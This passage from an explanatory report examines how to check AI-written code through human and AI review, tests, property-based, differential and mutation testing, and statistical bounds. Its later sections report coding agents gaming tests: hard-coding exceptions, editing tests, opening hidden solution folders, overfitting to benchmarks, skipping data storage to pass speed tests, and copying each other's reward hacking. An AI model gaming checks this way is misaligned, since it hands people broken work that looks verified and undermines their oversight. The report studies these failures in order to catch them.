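Reviewers also judge code partly by its author, which is not a reliable guide even when the author is human. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code with different labels. The engineers rated code lower for quality, readability and security when it was labelled as a junior author's work. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs until the researchers required at least one.

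An agent has no career or reputation in the team, so reviewers need other reasons to trust its work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. Respondents paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent when reviewing AI-written changes. For these changes, 55% said working through the critical cases themselves most often convinces them to approve, compared with 29% for human-written changes. If they ran out of time to resolve a doubt, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one.

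These are reviewers' own accounts of what they do, and distrust doesn't always lead to better reading. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The label made them look for longer, by up to 60% on complex code, but their eye movements showed no more thorough reading. In an earlier experiment described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), however, people who knew that a model had written the code searched and verified more. In open-source projects, people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones, according to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

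### When an AI review comes first

Many teams have a model review a change before a person does. Tufano and colleagues tested how this affects the human reviewer. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, and 29 developers with professional experience did 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developer had no help; in another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT; and in the rest, they started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

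Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether or not they started from ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT had identified 42% on average, and the developers who started from its review found few other planted problems. They kept most of its comments and tended to stay near the lines it had flagged. Their comments covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone. Developers with the review reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

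ChatGPT missed one serious fault in a program that converts numbers between bases. The code used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16, so it would have converted 255 to 377 instead of FF. One comment that ChatGPT did make was that some sound code might benefit from an explanation of its conditions. Two independent developers rated that comment as minor.

With only 24 reviews in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also used ChatGPT with GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models. A better AI review would clearly help in one way, because developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it. But they saved no time, since they still had to check each comment against the code. The researchers suggest showing people the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments, so that it doesn't determine where they look.

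### What makes code easier to check

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a change and decide whether to accept a suggested revision to it. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. As in the Microsoft study, whether the author was labeled as a human or an AI made no clear difference.

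The size of a change also affects how well people review it. Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which bigger changes received a lower proportion of useful comments. If a reviewer can't describe a change's purpose in one sentence, or the change touches more than five unrelated files, GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* advises asking for a smaller one. An agent can usually divide its work easily, which also helps when reviewers are short of time.

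Each piece of the code has to make sense on its own. For the online shop, the agent could put the refund calculation in a function that takes an order and the returned items and calculates the amount, without touching the database or sending any money. A reviewer could then check the arithmetic without understanding the payment system. If the calculation were spread across four files, the reviewer would have to keep all four in mind.

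*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes that code can be easy to review and still be wrong, and that a correct change may be hard to review if nobody gives the reasons for it. Reviewers in its survey wanted changes with a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, and evidence beyond the automatic tests.

An agent's stated reasons give the reviewer something definite to check. Suppose the agent writes that refunds can't exceed payments because an order's total never changes after checkout. The reviewer can search for code that changes totals, though the claim alone isn't evidence that the code is correct. The search might turn up a tool that customer service uses to give money back after complaints. A customer who paid £24, received £6 for a late delivery and then returned everything would get another £24, or £30 in all.

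A reviewer who reads an explanation without checking it may be worse off than one who has no explanation. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with none. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between pairs of AI-written security fixes that had all passed their tests. Participants favoured fixes that made clear how they removed the weakness. That preference is sensible if the account is true, but a model can write an equally clear account of a fix that doesn't work.

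GitHub recommends choosing the most important path through a change and following it from input to output, including unusual values and every permission check. For the refund code, a reviewer could imagine a customer returning the same mug twice, write down what the second refund should be, and work through the code to see what it would refund. If the amounts differ, either the code is wrong or the reviewer has misunderstood it.

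## Can other AI models do the review?

In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper from June 2026, Martin Monperrus argues that agents should review and approve most changes. He thinks they can serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to passing on knowledge, at lower cost. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, while a person often reads only the changed lines. It can also fix a problem, run the tests and write an explanation for anyone who wants one. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review and can wait more than a day for a response to their own changes.

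Monperrus also calls it a dead end to have agents write code that people must approve. People can't find subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve changes because the tests pass. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and people read less carefully. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and a person step in only if the agents are unsure or the change is risky.

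The experiments in the previous section support the complaint about human reviewers, who missed a third of the planted faults in short, unfamiliar programs. But agents might miss just as many, and the paper presents no new measurements. Whether its proposal works depends on how often agents approve bad changes and whether a second agent catches faults the first one missed.

### How many known bugs agents find

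Many benchmarks for AI review compare a model's comments with a human reviewer's, which penalises the model for finding a real bug that the human missed. Yang and colleagues instead built CRBugBench from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Its open-source part has 1,000 changes from 98 projects. In half of them, a reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the change was merged.

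In the other half, the bug was found only after merging, so the researchers had to work out which change had caused it. They took the lines altered by the later fix and looked up which earlier change had last modified them. This method can wrongly pick out a change that only tidied the code, so they used a model to filter those out. They checked 40 of the benchmark's bugs by hand and found that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

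Each agent received the codebase, the change and its description, but wasn't told that there was a bug. It listed its findings with the most serious first, and three AI judges decided whether any finding matched the known bug. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

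Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards. It makes sense that the first group was easier, since people had already spotted those bugs by reading the code. The second figure is more impressive because human reviewers had missed all of those bugs. Human reviewers and Opus 5 together would have caught all of the first group and 64.2% of the second, or 82.1% overall. But the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found yet, so the share of all bugs caught could be lower.

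Agents' bug detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large proprietary codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. Agents also missed more bugs in changes that were large, mixed several kinds of file, or were meant to fix another bug. They were worse at finding usability problems and less severe bugs, and people were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

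Agents usually found the faulty file. Opus 5 commented on it in 91.9% of its reviews but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 75%. Sometimes the author's explanation of the code misled it. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the author stated in both the description and a code comment what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved the change.

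CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, which are rejections of correct changes. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't count toward its score were valid. An agent that flagged everything might score well on the benchmark and still be useless for deciding what to merge.

### How often agents approve wrong changes

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both kinds of error. The researchers gave AI reviewers 90 patches, or code changes, that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests for the task. The researchers labelled 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, mostly because those 55 failed a stricter set of tests. The 55 were plausible-but-wrong patches, which pass the available tests without doing what was asked.

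Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the original request and the whole codebase, and could run the code and write their own tests. In the table, the first figure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that the reviewer approved, and the second is the share of correct patches that it rejected.

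| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 6% | 47% / 6% | 45% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 6% | 60% / 9% | 49% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 6% | 64% / 20% | 51% / 11% |

Even the best setting approved 45% of the wrong patches. More effort helped every model, but Opus barely improved beyond medium effort. At low effort, Opus sometimes approved patches without any reasoning.

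These rates may overstate the reviewers' errors, because the stricter tests sometimes check behaviour that the request never mentioned. For example, a request might ask for correct refunds on returned mugs, and a strict test might check what happens when a customer returns zero mugs. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request didn't seem to require what the failing test checked. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the other 23, or 35%. Only six patches clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus accepted one of those. Opus itself judged what the requests required, and no person checked its judgements, so the actual rate of false acceptance is uncertain.

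The written feedback also suggests that some approvals were differences of opinion. The models approved wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong but decided that it didn't matter or was outside the request. A team could ask a person to check every approval that comes with a specific concern, but the researchers didn't analyse the feedback on correct patches, so it is hard to say how much extra work this would create. Another 106 of the 290 approvals raised no concern, so Monperrus's plan to call in people when agents are unsure would miss them.

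Django is also a famous project, and Opus had apparently seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the text of the requests, it reproduced 67% of the lines in those fixes, not counting lines that already appeared in the requests. Remembering the fixes didn't seem to help it review patches. Opus approved 71% of wrong patches when its review drew on memory of the official fix, and 46% otherwise. The remembered cases may have been harder, but Opus may also have approved patches because they resembled the fix it knew.

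These rates depend heavily on the type of fault. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) planted bugs in programs and found that AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs but rejected 14–16% of the correct ones. A planted bug breaks code that was otherwise right, whereas a plausible but wrong patch usually does most of what was asked, so the reviewer has to notice what is missing. The Django result is probably the better guide to the faults that remain after an agent has worked until its tests pass.

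### What share of approved code is still wrong?

When a reviewer has a false acceptance rate of 45%, much less than 45% of the code it approves is wrong, because most incoming patches are correct. Shen and colleagues found that 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. Suppose 1,000 such patches arrive, of which 167 are wrong and 833 are correct. Opus at high effort approves about 76 of the wrong ones and 785 of the correct ones, so 8.8% of the 861 approved patches are wrong. With Haiku at low effort, 14.3% of the approved patches are wrong.

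If the 32 disputed patches were fine, and the same proportion held for all incoming patches, the share of wrong patches would drop to about 7% among incoming patches and about 3% among those Opus approved. On either count, Opus catches between half and two thirds of the wrong patches. That is useful, but a team that merges hundreds of changes a week would still merge several wrong ones.

The result also depends on the quality of the incoming code. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, 32.5% of the patches Opus approved would be wrong.

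### Would a second reviewer help?

Monperrus's main answer to missed defects is to have several agents review each change and require them to agree. If two reviewers each accept a wrong patch with probability p, and their errors are independent, both accept it with probability p², or about 20% when p = 0.45.

But reviewers tend to have correlated errors. The correlation r measures how strongly their errors coincide, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the reviewers always make the same mistakes. The probability that both accept a wrong patch is then

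p² + r·p(1 − p).

The second term is the extra risk from shared mistakes. With p = 0.45 and r = 0.5, both reviewers accept 33% of wrong patches instead of 20%. With r = 1 they accept 45%, and the second review adds nothing.

The Django experiment gives a rough estimate of r for two models from the same company. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors had been independent, they would both have accepted about 13 of the same patches. They actually both accepted 21, which makes r about 0.57.

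Requiring both reviewers to approve a patch would therefore achieve little. With 16.7% of incoming patches wrong, 9.1% of those approved by Opus at medium effort would be wrong, compared with about 8% of those approved by both reviewers. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the figure for both would be about 5.5%. The pair would also reject more correct patches than Opus alone, since either reviewer could block one.

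### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Long before language models, engineers tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently, running all the versions and taking a majority vote on each answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked 27 programmers at two universities to each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification without talking to each other. They ran the programs on a million random inputs. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, often in the geometry.

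In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents, using the same specification. This is the same Monperrus who argues for replacing human review. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed an initial screening. In a test on a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

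Most of the faulty programs contained the same error. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents wrote code that calculates the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The error appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

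Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. A vote easily overrules one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement voting would have given if the programs had failed independently, and the figure was below 30% when all five programs came from the same model.

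Both studies are about writing code, but judging has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth:

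k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. These were language tasks, so the numbers may differ for code.

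Different models can agree on a wrong answer for several reasons. They are trained on much of the same text, including the same popular but mistaken solutions, and some problems are hard for any reviewer. If the request is ambiguous or wrong, every reviewer also starts from the same bad instructions. For example, every model could correctly report that the mug shop's code follows the refund rule when it refunds £8, even if the rule is wrong.

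Better models may still miss each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but different models may increasingly make the same ones.

### Agent reviewers in real projects

Agents already review a lot of open-source code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that agents had started more than half of them. Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggested code changes, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Developers may ignore good advice, but the low rate suggests that many of the agents' rejected suggestions weren't worth acting on. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull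 Requests* (Fatima and Bangash, 2026) studied 7,416 automated comments on agents' pull requests and found them clear and concise but only moderately relevant to the code.

Few of these reviews were independent in Monperrus's sense. In the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed code written by an agent, it was reviewing its own code 94% of the time.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, compares 1.02 million pull requests from before and after projects adopted AI reviewers. Two of the three groups of projects reached decisions faster once agents were reviewing, by 2.5 and 4.5 days per thousand changed lines. Review quality didn't improve, but the researchers measured it by warning signs in the process rather than bug counts. One such sign was relying on a single reviewer for at least half of an author's changes. A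 bot that reviews everything triggers that warning automatically, so the study is weak evidence that agent review makes code worse.

It does show how the human role can shrink. Often an agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. Monperrus thinks this kind of approval provides no assurance, although here it came after an agent's review.

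### How to get more from AI reviewers

Results are mixed on whether using a different model as the reviewer reduces shared mistakes. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol combine the findings of three separate reviews. The combined review caught 68.0% of the bugs that people had found before merging when all three reviews came from the same model, and 66.8% when they came from three different models. A single review caught 65.6% and cost less than a third as much. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings worked better. It caught 71.3% of the bugs and cost no more than the usual review. The same instruction barely helped Opus 5, which already reported more.

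Review by a different model can also do harm if the reviewer is weaker than the author. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had one model revise another's solutions to programming problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent running GPT-5.5, it fixed 26 wrong solutions and broke 5 correct ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude's original solutions were correct more often, so Codex had fewer errors to fix and more correct solutions to break. A team can limit the damage by having the reviewer report problems without changing the code, and by rerunning the tests after every revision.

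Another remedy is to hide the author's notes, so the reviewer has to work out what the code does. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that hiding the description and commit messages restored most of the detections that reviewers had lost to misleading notes. The reviewer still needs the original request, or it can't tell whether the change does the right thing. It could read the author's explanation after recording its own findings, much as Tufano and colleagues suggest for people who work with AI reviews. Comments inside the code can also mislead, as the Selenium case shows, and they are harder to remove.

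Reviewers could also run the code far more often. On CRBugBench, agents spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running anything. Because it ran the code, Opus 5 found a few bugs that other models missed. One of these bugs was in a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. Opus fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on some of them. The code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages Opus tested.

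A reviewer that runs the code can also give people evidence they can check. In the Django experiment, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included an input with its output, or a command with its result. An engineer can run that command, but still has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong. In 18 of the 27 false alarms, the reviewer had found a real defect that was also in the project's official fix.

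Asking the reviewer to propose a fix has a similar benefit. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found that requesting an explanation and a fix hardly changed how many buggy programs the reviewers accepted, but it gave developers an edit they could test. An approval is much harder to check in this way, because the reviewer can at best list the inputs it tried, while one failing input is enough to show that a patch is wrong.

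## What do passing tests show?

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result on one input, but the code may still fail on others. How much a long run of passes shows depends on how the tester chose the inputs and whether the agent that wrote the code could see them.

### How many passes are enough?

Suppose the mug shop's code calculates the wrong refund for a fraction p of customers' returns. A tester picks a real return at random, works out the correct refund and compares it with the code's. This test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tester picks n returns independently, the probability that every test passes is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

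A high failure rate would make n passes in a row unlikely. Statisticians often set the limit at 5%, so the highest failure rate that still fits the result is the solution of

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 passes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a shop that handles a million returns a year could still get 300 of them wrong. Abenhaïm's thirty or so sessions without a bug give a bound of nearly 10%.

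A failure rate of 0.03% may be good enough for mugs, but flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft should fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. Showing this by testing would take about three billion simulated flights without a failure, or about 3,400 years with a thousand simulators running day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could avoid this problem. Combining several separately written programs doesn't help, because nobody can show by experiment that they fail independently at such low rates.

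Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while noting that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to break. The returns in the test have to resemble future ones, so a sample from March is weak evidence about a new offer in December. The tester's figures have to be right. And the code has to stay the same, so if a test fails and an agent repairs the code, the count starts again from zero.

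### When the author can see the tests

The calculation assumes that the code was finished before the tester picked the returns. But agents usually run the tests and change the code until everything passes. This process produces a clean result whatever the failure rate is, so the formula no longer gives a bound.

An extreme case is a program that stores the 10,000 test returns with their correct refunds and refunds nothing on any other return. It passes every test but gives nearly every customer the wrong refund. A tester who drew 300 new returns after the program was finished would see it fail. If a program passed all 300, that result would bound its failure rate at 1%, which the 10,000 visible tests can't do.

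Code can fit its tests too closely without anyone intending it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used one set of tests to repair small programs and a separate set to judge the repairs. Automatic repairs often passed the first set and failed the second, and so did some repairs by novice programmers.

Hidden tests also lose value if an agent can keep trying them. A program that fails on 1% of returns has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. If an agent submits 20 different programs with that failure rate, and their results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck and the team accepts it. Drawing new tests for each submission doesn't solve this, because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The team has to account for the number of attempts or test the chosen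 program again on new tests.

### Getting more from each test

Testing with random returns finds rare faults slowly, and working out the right refund for each return is tedious. Four techniques each help with one of these problems, and none requires the engineer to follow the agent's code in detail.

Property-based testing replaces the expected result with a rule that should hold for every input, and software generates the inputs. The shop's rule might be that refunds never exceed payments. Suppose three mugs cost £20 on offer, and the code divides the price equally and rounds each share to the nearest penny. The refund for each mug is then £6.67, and a customer who returns all three gets £20.01. A person choosing examples by hand might well pick prices that divide evenly, but a generator that tries thousands of prices will soon find one that doesn't. Good tools then remove items from the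 failing order as long as the test still fails, so the engineer sees three mugs instead of forty products.

Fuzzing sends a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs and checks for crashes, so engineers don't need to supply the right answers. A fuzzer might send the refund code an order for zero mugs, which crashes the code when it divides the discount by the number of items. But the fuzzer wouldn't detect an incorrect £8 refund, because the code would keep running.

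Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should produce the same output, then checks whether they do. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions that a machine can run, suit this method because most major languages have several. The compiler researcher John Regehr's group makes two tools that generate random C programs for testing compilers. One of them, Csmith, can't determine what its programs should print, so testers build each program with two compilers and compare the results. The other, YARPGen, computes the correct output as it generates the program. In *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr report finding more than 220 bugs in three leading compilers that had already been through years of other testing.

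Engineers still have to interpret the results, because two correct programs can give different outputs, for example when they choose different routes of equal length. Programs can also agree on a wrong answer, as many of the missile-interceptor programs did.

Mutation testing checks the tests rather than the code. A tool makes a small change to the program and checks whether any test fails. Suppose the shop offers free delivery on orders of at least £100, and the tool changes "at least 100" to "more than 100". Tests with orders of £50 and £150 pass either way, so they don't check what happens at exactly £100. Adding a test with a £100 order would catch the change. The engineer learns which behaviour is untested and only needs to know what the shop should do in that case.

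Mutation testing is a stricter measure than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A test that calls the refund function and checks only that the result is a number may run every line, but it would pass with almost any refund. Mutation testing is slow, however. If the tests take two minutes, running them once for each of 1,000 changes takes about 33 hours on a single machine. Somebody also has to identify the changes that make no difference to behaviour. If all prices are whole pounds, "at least 100" and "more than 99" mean the same thing, so no test can pass with one and fail with the other.

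### Tests written by AI

Agents can write tests as well as code. The best evidence on how useful these tests are comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which was also the source of the stricter tests in the Django review experiment. *SWE-ABS* used GPT-5 to add tests to all 500 problems in SWE-benchVerified. The model read each request and its official fix and wrote extra tests. It then wrote more for any related lines of code that those tests never ran. Finally, it wrote wrong versions of the fix that still passed the existing tests, and added new tests to reject them.

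The 30 leading agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One request was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, but a password in Django's settings might be a number. The original test used only the password "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert numbers to text. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in another 35.

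GPT-5's first attempt at extra tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the problems. Covering the remaining lines raised this only to 198, and writing tests against the deliberately wrong versions raised it to 251. The whole process cost about $5 for each problem it improved.

AI-written tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected all 500 problems and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of the official fix that a correct patch doesn't need. They repaired these tests before counting the results above. If they had dropped the 53 problems instead, the tests would have rejected 15.2% of the patches.

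Even the repaired tests contain errors. Shen and colleagues rechecked 90 of the verdicts on Django patches. Of the 60 patches that the tests had rejected, 8 were acceptable, mostly because a test required a detail such as a particular function name. Of the 30 that the tests had accepted, 3 were wrong on inputs that no test covered. Because the tests wrongly reject some patches and wrongly accept others, "about a fifth" is a reasonable but imprecise estimate. It is also lower than the share that METR's maintainers would have rejected, partly because the maintainers also judged code quality.

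Tests written by people can also be too strict and reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a request to show type information in diagrams. The official tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a working patch fails if it gives the function another name. Of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that enforced such details, and 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. Before rejecting a patch, an engineer who can't judge the code should therefore read the failing test and check whether anyone asked for what it requires.

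### A compiler that passed 99% of its tests

Anthropic's C compiler, which a team of agents wrote in two weeks, shows that good test results can leave much about a program's correctness unknown. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests. Agents work on whatever problem the tests define, so they will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

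When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, Carlini used an established compiler, GCC, as the oracle. A program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had probably compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the agents replaced some of those files with GCC's versions until they found the ones the new compiler had miscompiled.

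*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* predicts that the compiler "will not generalize" because of the fixed values in its code. Early random testing seemed to support this, since the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026) then tested it more thoroughly by running YARPGen until the compiler mistranslated a program, cutting that program down to a few lines, and giving it to OpenAI's Codex to fix the fault. One fault concerned arithmetic on unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. In C, negating an unsigned 8 gives 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as −8.

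After 11 fixes, the compiler handled about 200,000 new YARPGen programs in a row, then about 200,000 from Csmith, although Codex had never seen a Csmith failure. Because these programs were new, the 3/n formula applies, and the failure rate on each tool's programs is probably below one in 65,000. If the compiler had been built around its original tests, 11 small repairs wouldn't have been enough. Regehr concludes that the compiler was reasonably close to working on the part of C that the tools cover, which neither the 99% score nor the essay's prediction had shown.

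Neither tool covers the whole language. Both generate only valid programs, so they can't show whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code (2026) found that it often accepts them, including programs that declare two variables with the same name in the same scope. The blog suggests that Claude learned mainly from code that compiles and so saw few of the errors a compiler must catch. Regehr also expects more basic bugs outside the tools' range, and says that people who work on production compilers wouldn't consider this one even a useful prototype.

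### Gaming the tests

Most of the faults so far look like ordinary mistakes, but an agent can also pass a test by defeating its purpose. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. An engineer with no knowledge of databases could have caught this by saving a record, restarting the database and checking that the record was still there, but apparently none of the tests did this.

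Speed tests are particularly easy to game. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database system written by agents. Its makers reported that it was at least 22 times as fast as Umbra, a very fast research database, on a standard benchmark called TPC-H. The blog's author was suspicious before looking at the code, because Umbra answers all of the benchmark's questions in about 540 milliseconds on the author's machine, and just reading the necessary data from memory takes about 280 milliseconds. No ordinary method could therefore be much more than twice as fast as Umbra.

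The largest gains came from working out much of the answer while loading the data, before timing began. A second version of GenDB-V skipped most of this preparation and was about three times as fast as its rivals. But the agents had used their knowledge of the program that generates TPC-H's data when writing the database. That program always puts customer number k in row k − 1, so the database could go straight to the right row. The database checks whether the data follows this pattern, so its answers may be correct on other data, but a real shop's customers won't be numbered this way and the speed won't carry over.

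Luu describes a simpler case in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*. An agent spent a month speeding up a text-search program using a public set of benchmarks, and the program became heavily specialised for them. When the agent learned there was also a hidden set, it made the improvements more general. Performance on the hidden set then became acceptable, though still not better than an established program's.

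### How often agents do it

Measured rates vary so much that a single figure is useful only if the reader knows how it was measured. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave five models 89 programming tasks. In each task, they left a folder containing the solution and the tests, and software recorded whether the agent opened those files. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent opened them under each set of instructions.

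| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The first column probably overstates the problem, because neither the task nor the note explaining the folder's files told the agent to stay out. In one of these runs, Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to start again without it. The middle column is more worrying and closer to ordinary work, because a team can forbid shortcuts in general but can't list those it hasn't thought of. Even a specific ban may leave a loophole. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it reasoned that it could still run the files. The agents opened the folder more often on harder tasks,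 where a reviewer is least able to check the work. The software recorded only this kind of shortcut, so agents may have taken others.

In other measurements by Roth and colleagues, four of the five models (all except Gemini) gamed at most 2% of tasks on a benchmark called EvilGenie, but between 78% and 100% on ImpossibleBench.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the specification, so that an agent could pass them only by gaming them. For example, one test required a function that recognises prime numbers to return false for 7. The instructions gave the specification priority, so an agent should have left the test failing and reported the contradiction. Many agents instead added a line that treats 7 as an exception. Others edited the tests, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Some made the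 function count its calls and return different outputs for the same input.

ImpossibleBench shows what agents do when they can't pass tests honestly. This situation is uncommon, but it arises when a test contains a mistake. On one group of tasks, GPT-5 gamed the tests on 92% when told to pass them all, and on 1% when told to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Stricter wording helped much less on larger, more realistic tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

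### Cheating that spreads

Agents often work in teams and read each other's code, so if one games a test, others may do the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

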